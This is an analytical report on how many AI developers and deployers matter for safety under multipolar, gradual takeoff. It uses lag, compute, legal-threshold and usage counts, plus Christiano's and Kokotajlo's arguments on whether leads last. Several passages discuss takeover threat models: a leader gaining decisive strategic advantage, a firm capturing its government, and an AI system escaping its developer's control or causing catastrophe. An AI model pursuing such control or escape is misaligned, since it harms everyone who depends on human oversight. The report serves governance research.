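# Which actors matter for AI safety when there are several important developers and progress is gradual

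## The argument and the terms it uses

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, technical standards, company policies and agreements between states. People who work on it or fund it don't have time to try to influence everyone involved, so they have to judge whose decisions are worth the effort. For example, a foundation can fund policy work in Washington, Brussels or Singapore. An official can spend the next two years on a domestic AI law or on a treaty, and a researcher can study one company closely or ten in outline.

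Which actors matter for AI safety depends a good deal on how many will shape the outcome. If one company or state builds the AI system that determines who holds power afterwards and whether people stay in control, safety depends mostly on that actor and on the one or two rivals close enough to pressure it to move faster. A government without influence over any of them can do little. If there are several important developers, more actors are worth influencing. The number may also grow if capabilities improve without a sudden jump, or if the main danger is what people deliberately do with AI, and some of the added actors may be outside the United States and China.

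The actors that matter for AI safety can be of two kinds, frontier developers and deployers. A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A deployer uses a model or offers it to others, whether or not it trained the model. For example, a bank that runs a model it bought in its fraud department is a deployer, and so is a cloud company that rents out someone else's model.

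### Aird's case for a longer list

*Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (Aird, 2022) briefly argues for the longer list of actors. Michael Aird was a researcher in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He posted the note on 11 February 2022 in *MichaelA's Quick takes*, his thread of short pieces on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. The note is about the European Union, but he expected similar reasons to apply to other regions with different strength. For instance, he had heard the argument that Singapore could be surprisingly important because China often copies its laws.

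Aird sorts the reasons into two families. One is about AI development elsewhere, especially in the US, China and the UK, which EU law might influence by four routes:

- the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because firms apply them everywhere or other governments copy them;
- copying for other reasons, for example because officials abroad are busy or lack expertise, or because a law already tried in Europe is easier to defend;
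- soft power, meaning diplomacy and a shift in what people regard as normal regulation;
- use of the EU as a testing ground, where advocates learn which rules work before they push for them in countries where more is at stake.

The other family is about development and deployment inside the EU. This would matter if a European actor took the lead, or became a main "laggard", close enough behind to affect the leader's behaviour. It would also matter if there were many important developers and deployers, some of them European. Aird thinks this last case could happen if development is highly multipolar, if takeoff is slow or continuous, and/or if misuse and structural risk outweigh accident risk. There might then be "3-10 quite important" developers and deployers, instead of just the leader and one or two laggards. He thinks EU actors are "decently likely" to be among them, and more likely than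 most states, regions or companies elsewhere.

Aird wrote the note quickly, said the topic was outside his expertise, and added that the EU was probably already getting enough attention from AI governance people. He gave no evidence for the figure of three to ten, which he introduced with "say", and no argument that it follows from the conditions. He also ranked this family of reasons below the other, which concerns the EU's influence on development elsewhere. Longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, mostly cared about the EU for that influence, and this seemed to Aird "the correct focus".

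That ranking was not the result of someone testing the domestic reasons and finding them weak. Aird was not sure he had seen careful analysis of whether an EU actor could lead, or careful consideration of the other two possibilities. His *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* (2022), which he later updated, includes a 2023 project idea on the broader question of how much good or harm policy work outside the US and China does.

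The conditions also matter to someone who prefers the family of arguments about influence abroad. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* (MathiasKB, 2022), published a month before Aird's note, argues that the importance of the Brussels effect depends heavily on how AI develops.

Aird's sentence joins three claims with "and/or". Any of them could be true while the others are false, and each would lengthen the list for a different reason.

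### Multipolar development

Multipolar development is a situation in which several developers shape how advanced AI turns out and none can dictate to the rest. Claiming that development is multipolar is almost the same as concluding that there will be several important actors, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether that claim is true.

The right way to count actors also depends on what one hopes to change. Someone trying to change company policy would count five frontier developers under one national law as five actors, while someone trying to change the law might count them as one. Aird refers variously to developers, states and regions. The count can also change over time, and the relevant number is how many developers there are in the years when the important decisions are made.

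Development can be multipolar even if takeoff is fast and misuse is not the main worry. For example, six firms in four countries could all learn of the same new training method and, within a few weeks of one another, use it to go from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones. The main danger would then be that one of those systems escapes its developer's control, even though nobody intends harm.

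### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Much of this vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts takeoffs by duration. A fast one lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later writers use "slow" more loosely. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. In this report, a slow takeoff is one that lasts years or longer, so that institutions have time to respond. This includes part of Bostrom's moderate range.

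A continuous takeoff is one in which each system is only somewhat better than the last. Aird writes "slow/continuous" as if the two went together, and often they would, but a continuous takeoff can also be fast in calendar time. If developers released a slightly better model every week, the whole takeoff could take half a year, and a parliament that needs three years to pass a law would not benefit from the continuity.

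The pace of takeoff affects which actors matter because it affects whether a small lead can give one developer a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. If takeoff lasts one month, a developer two months ahead of its nearest rival will finish before the rival begins, and may be able to stop the rival from ever finishing. If takeoff lasts ten years, both will be in the middle of it for nearly the whole decade, and a two-month lead is unlikely to make much difference.

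This is only a tendency, and a slow takeoff can still have a single winner. A state project might keep a three-year lead throughout a fifteen-year takeoff by guarding its methods and buying most of the world's advanced chips, while everyone's main fear is that its system will stop obeying it. Progress would be slow, but one actor would make the important decisions and misuse would be a secondary concern. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* lists a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo on this possibility, whose title begins "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic a[dvantage]".

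According to the same entry, whether a technology gives a decisive advantage depends on the holder's situation: one that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This makes it hard to tell from the size of a lead whether it is decisive. For example, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but people disagree about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. Some think it could have, by striking Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Others doubt it, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army.

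The concept of a decisive strategic advantage also doesn't identify every dangerous developer. An AI system that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would never have held such an advantage, because it would not have ended up dominating anything. So a developer well behind the leader, with no prospect of overpowering anyone, may still be able to cause a catastrophe. Excluding followers because they cannot win assumes that they also cannot do serious damage.

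### Misuse, loss of control and structure

The remaining condition is about the kind of harm to expect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, set out the division that Aird uses. Most discussion at the time sorted risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include faked video for political disruption and drones used as mobile bombs. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. It is now more commonly called loss-of-control risk, the risk that an AI system causes serious harm that its developers and users did not intend.

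Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that these two categories cover only the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system failing. They added structural risk, which arises from competition and incentives among actors, without any of them intending harm or any system failing. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped cause a war that many of them entered defensively. A possible AI counterpart is software that gets better at tracking missile submarines. Each nuclear state would then have reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government might feel pressed to escalate first.

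They tell the categories apart by asking whose behaviour would have to change. With misuse it is the malicious person, and with an accident it is the engineer, who might have been more careful or competent. With structural risk, changing any single actor's behaviour may leave the danger about as great as before. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set it off.

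Real cases mix the categories. In the fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash had at first looked like a failure of machine vision. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* disagree about the word "accident". One of them, Rohin Shah, observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Most disasters will involve some malice, some incompetence and some bad incentives, so a claim that one kind of risk "outweighs" another can only be rough. Such a claim is still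 usable because the three causes call for action by different people.

Misuse can be the main danger even in a world with one developer and a fast takeoff. Suppose a single firm leaps far ahead of everyone and sells millions of customers access to a system that does exactly what they ask, and one of them asks for help making a toxin. There is no second developer to worry about, but the companies that resell access and the governments that police the customers now matter too. Misuse being the main danger adds to the actors who matter only if many people are able to misuse the system. If the leading developer, or the government that controls it, is the most likely to misuse it, then misuse is still the largest risk but no more actors matter than before.

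Structural risk complicates Aird's argument in another way. It requires at least two competing parties, but they need not be developers. Two nuclear states, for example, could frighten each other with tracking software from the same supplier. This adds to the list of important actors. But if Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right that changing one actor's behaviour often leaves such a risk unchanged, a government can be one of ten important actors and still achieve little alone. Changing everyone's behaviour together would help, and a state may matter mainly for its ability to bring that about.

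### Priorities without a single leader

Six months before Aird's note, Addison (2021) raised the practical difficulty on the EA Forum in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* He had for years expected "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", which had given him a concrete idea of what to do. He thought people should get the top AI labs concerned about safety, so that the labs would be receptive to the best available research when they came close to human-level AI. He also thought people should solve the alignment problem (making an AI system pursue what its designers intend) as rigorously as possible, because there would be only one attempt. By August 2021 he was at least half persuaded that takeoff would be slow and that there would be many developers, and he had "much less idea" what to do about that. He expected labs to become harder to persuade as the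 money at stake grew, and he worried most about a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts back on safety because its rivals do.

In reply, Steve Byrnes, who was himself working on alignment, said he still thought such research was a top priority in either world. His reason was the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money and computing power that a safe system needs than an unsafe one. A low tax helps careful developers win a race with one winner, but when there are many developers, all of them have to accept the tax. Byrnes thought they might all agree to 1% more training time, but would be much less likely to agree to a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing. Addison had been assuming a tax of about 10%, and doubted that a trillion-dollar company would accept that without a great deal of public pressure. Another commenter, Mauricio, pointed out that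 a slow takeoff leaves time for small and medium-sized accidents to frighten people, and for regulators and customers to respond.

If Byrnes is right about who has to bear the burden, persuading the leader is enough when there is only one, but when any of eight developers could cause a disaster, the least willing one matters most. Laws may then be needed instead of persuasion, so any government that has jurisdiction over the unwilling developer matters too. Winning over one cooperative company also achieves less than it would have in the world Addison used to expect.

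The first step in judging which actors matter is to count the developers and deployers that could change the outcome and measure each follower's lag, the number of months since the leader first had the capability the follower has now. The second is to judge how fast progress is and whether leads last, because a lag that is trivial in a slow takeoff can be impossible to close in a fast one. The third is to work out who decides the outcome under misuse, loss of control and structural risk, taken separately. The fourth is to test what a regional actor such as the EU can do with its levers, the means by which an actor can change what developers or deployers do. The same test applies to middle powers, which are states or blocs that have no frontier developer but still have influence through their market, supply chain, diplomacy or laws. The last step is to compare the scenarios to see which actors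 stay important across several of them and which matter only if a single guess about the future is right.

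## Counting the developers and deployers that matter

A developer can count as important because its models are nearly as good as the best ones, it has a great deal of computing power, it has trained a model large enough to fall under a particular law, or many people use its products. These four tests give different lists of developers for late 2026.

### Lag behind the best model

The case for counting developers by how far they are behind the leader is that a close follower can push the leader to hurry, and can soon do whatever damage the leader can do now. But developers test their models on different benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), so there is often no single score for measuring the gap.

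Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, avoids this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and gives each AI model one number. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A follower's lag is the time between the leader passing the follower's best score and the follower reaching it. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so on these scores Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

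The scores are quite uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released three days later. Epoch therefore redraws the benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. It treats the follower as having caught up with an earlier model if it beats that model in at least 5% of the draws. Epoch used this rule to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, with closed models, which people can use only through a service. Averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the open-weight models were four months behind. The rule favors the follower, and the average would have been six months if Epoch had required a strictly higher score.

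Epoch AI also compared countries, using data up to December 2025. Every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but their average lag is longer than the four months for open-weight models, partly because it goes back to 2023. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after its release. The country comparison also used a stricter rule, under which a follower had to come within one point of the leader's score.

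More recent figures for the gap are similar or a little smaller. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which favours open models, put the gap on Epoch's index at five points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch's average of eight earlier in the year. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

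Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because a follower falls another day behind every day until it releases something better. A lag measured on release day will therefore usually be shorter than an average over several months. The trend could also reverse. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

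All of these figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight private, whose questions outsiders can't download. For each benchmark, the paper sets a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, reached several of these scores on 12 September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. By this method, open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

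The paper's main explanation is that developers of open models train on the public questions, either by accident or to get a good score. A model that has seen the questions will do well on them without being equally good at other things. The paper also speculates that the gap on real work is larger still, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more paying customers to learn from.

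Some of the difference may come from how people run the tests. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies can perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" group are private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of the subject. The private figure still seems the better guide to what a follower could do in the world, perhaps reduced slightly to account for these biases.

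Whether China is on the list depends on which estimate of its lag one uses. With a six-month cutoff, the Chinese developer Moonshot qualifies on public benchmarks but probably not on private ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag right at that cutoff in cybersecurity. The American closed developers are closer together. In Epoch's data up to May 2026, the best models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160, while the best from Alibaba and Z.ai, also Chinese, scored about 150. The French company Mistral was much further behind. Its Medium 3 scored 135 in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was already at 147.

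### Computing power

Computing power, or compute, is a better guide than benchmarks to who can build the next models and how many people each developer can serve, because benchmarks measure models that already exist. Compute is also harder to exaggerate, because large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling that outsiders can observe.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

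| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. The ranges for Google and Meta are especially wide because outsiders don't know how much of each company's compute goes to its AI lab. The order may also have changed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

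The table includes no Chinese developers because Epoch AI started with American developers, whose industry it knows better, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The omission isn't evidence that Chinese developers have little compute.

Some of the best evidence on China comes from Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat the buildings could remove, which indicates how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and arrived at about 81,000 H100-equivalents,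 with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. That share may since have fallen to 5.5%, as Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated on 27 November 2026, lists the site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

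You can't tell how much compute a Chinese developer has by comparing two buildings, since the developer can use several sites or rent chips abroad. But renting is getting harder. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners now face a 51% non-Chinese quota.

### Training compute above a legal threshold

Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply to itself before anyone has seen the model perform. California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law signed in September 2025, bases its test on the amount of computation used in training. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The law calls them "frontier developers", a narrower meaning of the term than usual. Its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million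 in annual revenue.

Few developers publish their models' training compute. In Epoch's data, xAI's Grok 3 is well over the threshold, at about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's more speculative estimates are 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which is below the threshold. Epoch gives no estimate for most of the newest closed models.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month. The smallest of the five American developers in the table above had six times as many at the end of 2025, so all five have almost certainly crossed the threshold or could do so whenever they liked. The whole of Horinger would need about five weeks. Chinese developers could probably cross it too, but their models for which Epoch has estimates are far below it. The highest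 estimate is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, a seventeenth of the threshold.

Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere very likely don't qualify. Epoch's speculative estimate for Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral released in 2024, is 2.3 × 10^24. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. H200s are about as fast as H100s for training, so 3,000 of them would have needed more than two and a half years to reach 10^26.

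Cohere's Command A, from 2025, has 111 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so the model would have passed the threshold only after about 150 trillion tokens, several times more than the largest training sets that developers have disclosed. Unless one of the two companies has since trained a far larger model, SB 53's duties for frontier developers don't apply to either.

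The threshold is weak because compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4 had six months earlier, with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated training compute. A list based on SB 53 would include Grok's developer but leave out Moonshot, which developed Kimi.

### Share of use

If harm comes from what people do with AI, or from failures in everyday use, a model with a billion users deserves more attention than a slightly better one with a thousand. Share of use is probably the most relevant test for those dangers, but it has the worst data of the four tests.

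Revenue is a rough measure of how much a developer's models are used. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue understates the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The report's foreword compares the models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone carriers kept buying after Congress had warned against it, because it was cheap and worked.

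The entries for use in the table below are the least certain. "Out" for the Chinese developers under the 10^26 test refers to the models that Epoch has estimates for.

| Test | In | Unclear | Probably out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of six months or less | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | SpaceXAI, Amazon, Moonshot, other leading Chinese developers | Mistral, Cohere |
| Compute comparable to the leaders' | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Leading Chinese developers | Mistral, Cohere |
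| A model above 10^26 operations | SpaceXAI, and almost certainly OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | Amazon | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral, Cohere |
| Large share of use | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Meta, SpaceXAI, leading Chinese developers | Mistral, Cohere |

Aird's guess of three to ten important developers fits this reasonably well, but his guess that European ones were "decently likely" to be among them has not fit so far.

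### Many firms, few governments

A simple count gives a dominant firm and a minor competitor equal weight. Economists and political scientists often use an effective number instead, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four firms each have a quarter of the market, the effective number is 4. If one firm has nearly all of it, the effective number is close to 1, however many small rivals there are.

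Suppose six firms have shares of 30, 30, 25, 5, 5 and 5 percent. The squares are 0.09, 0.09, 0.0625 and three times 0.0025, which add up to 0.25, so the six firms count as 4.0. Suppose also that two of the 5 percent firms are Chinese and the rest are American. The American share is then 90 percent and the Chinese share 10 percent. Their squares add up to 0.82, so the market counts as 1.2 states.

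So a market can have many firms and still involve very few governments, and the real figures show a similar pattern. Applying the formula to Epoch's compute estimates gives an effective number of 4.5 developers and exactly one state, although this calculation leaves out China. Revenue figures can include China. Comparing the revenue of its six leading companies with that of just OpenAI and Anthropic gives an effective number of 1.2 states, and adding Google's AI revenue would bring it closer to 1.

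It isn't always obvious which state a firm belongs to. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but its parent company is in California. Epoch's older data list Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, while the newer data list them only under the United States. Giving Britain half of Google DeepMind's compute raises the effective number of states among the five developers only from 1.0 to 1.3.

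The effective number is useful for working out whose rules would cover most of the market. It is much less useful if any one developer could cause a disaster, because the least careful of the six might be a firm with 5 percent of the market. The Chinese government would count for little by market share, but only it could regulate the two Chinese firms at home. An agreement that covered every firm would therefore need two governments, even though the effective number of governments is 1.2.

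### Deployers

Deployers need a separate count because they far outnumber developers and different governments have authority over them. The main groups are cloud providers, large users, and firms that adapt open-weight models.

Cloud providers are the easiest to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. All except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their compute.

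Much of this capacity serves someone other than the best-known developers. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A cloud provider can refuse a customer or close an account even when the model's developer is in another country. This matters for Chinese models, which spread partly through American chips and cloud services, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Counting cloud providers therefore adds several firms to the list but hardly any governments.

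Every country has large users of AI, such as banks, hospitals, armies and tax offices, and the state is often one of the largest, but few of them matter individually for the outcome. It makes sense to count a user if its purchases are large enough to change what a supplier offers, or if a failure in its systems would hurt many people who never chose to use AI. A national payment system would meet both criteria, while a law firm with a thousand staff would probably meet neither.

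Nobody can count the firms that adapt open-weight models. A firm can download a model, train it further on its own data, remove the developer's safeguards, and run the result on its own computers without telling anyone. Hosting companies are more visible. Epoch's data include tests of Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek and Z.ai models that ran on Together and Fireworks, two American companies that host open-weight models. A host can also change how well a model works, as the testers who ran private benchmarks found. So a government that wants to influence how people use Chinese models in its territory can start with the hosts, but it will miss everyone who runs a model privately.

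### How a count goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to count announcements. A model should count only once outsiders can use it, because a company may present it months earlier, or promise to publish the weights and then not do so. Such promises are common enough that Mozilla's chart of the top ten models has a separate category for weights promised but not released. Raschka avoids the problem by starting from the day a model's weights become public. Data centres can also be counted too early. At Horinger, one of the four buildings suitable for AI chips was complete by September 2026 but not yet running.

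That rule leads to the opposite mistake of ignoring a developer's unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka warns that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. If Anthropic had used its model internally for three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six months behind the real frontier instead of three. Moonshot may have unreleased models too, so the correction could be smaller. Still, a developer that makes its money by publishing early has less reason to hold models back than one that sells access to a closed model and can wait.

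A firm that relies on another firm's chips or models is also not independent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic and the start-ups Cursor and Reflection also use SpaceXAI's chips at Colossus 2. So two of Anthropic's rivals in the compute table are also its suppliers. Chinese developers that rent Nvidia chips abroad depend on Nvidia and on the US government, which decides what Nvidia may sell.

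Dependence on models is harder to see. The House committee argues that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the Chinese developers' lag is small partly because they have access to the leaders' models, and it could grow if they lost that access.

A dependent firm should still be on the list. Anthropic makes its own decisions about what to train and release, so it matters as well as its suppliers. The question is what a firm could still do if a supplier stopped. Anthropic rents from several companies and could probably move much of its work within months. A start-up that sells a lightly modified Kimi could keep using the weights it has, but if Moonshot stopped publishing new ones, the start-up would fall steadily further behind.

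## Judging the pace of progress and whether leads last

A list of the leading developers in late 2026 is useful only if the same developers will still be close together when they make their most important decisions. That depends on how fast AI improves and whether the followers speed up when the leader does. Much of the argument about this goes back to two essays, from 2018 and 2019.

### Christiano's case for continuous takeoff

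Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for continuous AI progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build one that is a little less intelligent. That earlier system would already transform the world, because the economy would grow almost as fast, and armies would be almost as strong, as with the better system. The better system would then be a small improvement in a world that AI had already changed.

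He didn't think AI's ability to improve AI would break this pattern. A system that speeds up AI research a little would come before one that speeds it up a lot, which would come before one that speeds it up enormously. Progress would get faster and faster, but without a jump.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano also proposed a test under which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even this "slow" takeoff would require the economy to grow by about 19% a year, faster than it ever has. At 3% a year, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

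Christiano's best-known opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought AI might go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. When the two discussed the essay in 2021, they disagreed mainly about the years before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Christiano expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. As he described the opposing view, the world would still look much as it did in 2018 right up to the point where someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

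Christiano now thinks takeoff could be very fast in calendar time. The podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, speaking for himself shortly after joining OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If that happened, the economy would hardly have had time for a four-year doubling, so takeoff could fail his own test for being slow even if each model was only slightly better than the last.

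### Kokotajlo's reply and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, attacked a conclusion that people often drew from Christiano's work. They expected growth to be continuous and spread among many projects, which would trade technology with one another or steal it. No project could then dominate, because there would always be others only slightly less powerful, and they could form a coalition against the frontrunner. Kokotajlo's argument against this had five steps:

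1. In a soft takeoff, AI changes the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.
2. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to take over the world. During and after the Industrial Revolution, it plausibly was.
3. The necessary lead therefore shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. Thirty years divided by 10 is three years, and divided by 100 it is 0.3 years, or less than four months.
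4. Leads of that size are fairly common, and someone could well have one in AI.
5. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that takeoff lasts.

One objection is that nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's answer was that spies at the time had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. A company in a soft takeoff could keep its ideas in one place and would have to protect them for only a few years.

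In his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had gone wrong at the fifth step by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the projects are like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind.

Real projects also learn from published work. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources, which help its competitors equally. The leader still gets slightly further ahead in total progress, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

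The correction weakens his argument without refuting it. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He added that it wouldn't have to fight its own government, since it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism. A commenter asked whether the ability to overpower rivals depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe", and thought there was probably a better model that worked that way. If so, a leading company could become more dangerous to its rivals even if its lead in time stayed constant, like the three-second gap between the cars in his example.

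People still often make the mistake Kokotajlo criticized, which is to conclude that if progress is gradual, several developers will matter. If one company released a slightly better model every month for two years while all its rivals lost access to advanced chips, progress would be continuous, but only one developer would matter at the end. Christiano's description of slow takeoff also allowed for an acceleration inside a single large firm.

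A smooth chart of AI progress is therefore no evidence that there will be many important developers. Such charts usually show the best model at each date, and the line would look the same whether one company made all those models or ten companies took turns making them. Anyone who argues from continuous progress to several important developers also has to show that ideas spread, that followers can afford the computing power, and that a small lead isn't decisive.

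### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some index and the leader gains one point a month. A follower repeats the leader's path six months late, so it scores 94. The leader then finds a way to use AI in its own research and starts gaining two points a month, so a year later it scores 124. The follower's score then depends on when, if ever, it speeds up too.

| What the follower does | Follower's score after a year | Gap | Lag |
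|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up on the same day as the leader | 118 | 6 points | 3 months |
| Repeats the leader's path six months late | 112 | 12 points | 6 months |
| Never speeds up | 106 | 18 points | 9 months |

The first row matches Kokotajlo's wind. The gap stays at six points, but the leader now covers six points in three months, so the lag halves. The second row matches the two cars, with a constant lag and a gap twice as large. In the last row, the follower falls another half month behind every month, and after two years its lag would be 15 months.

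The gap is more relevant to whether the leader could overpower the follower, while the lag is more relevant to the risk that a dangerous ability will spread. A government that needs five months to prepare hospitals or banks has enough time in the last two rows but not in the first. So a shorter lag can be bad for safety, even though it means no single developer is in control.

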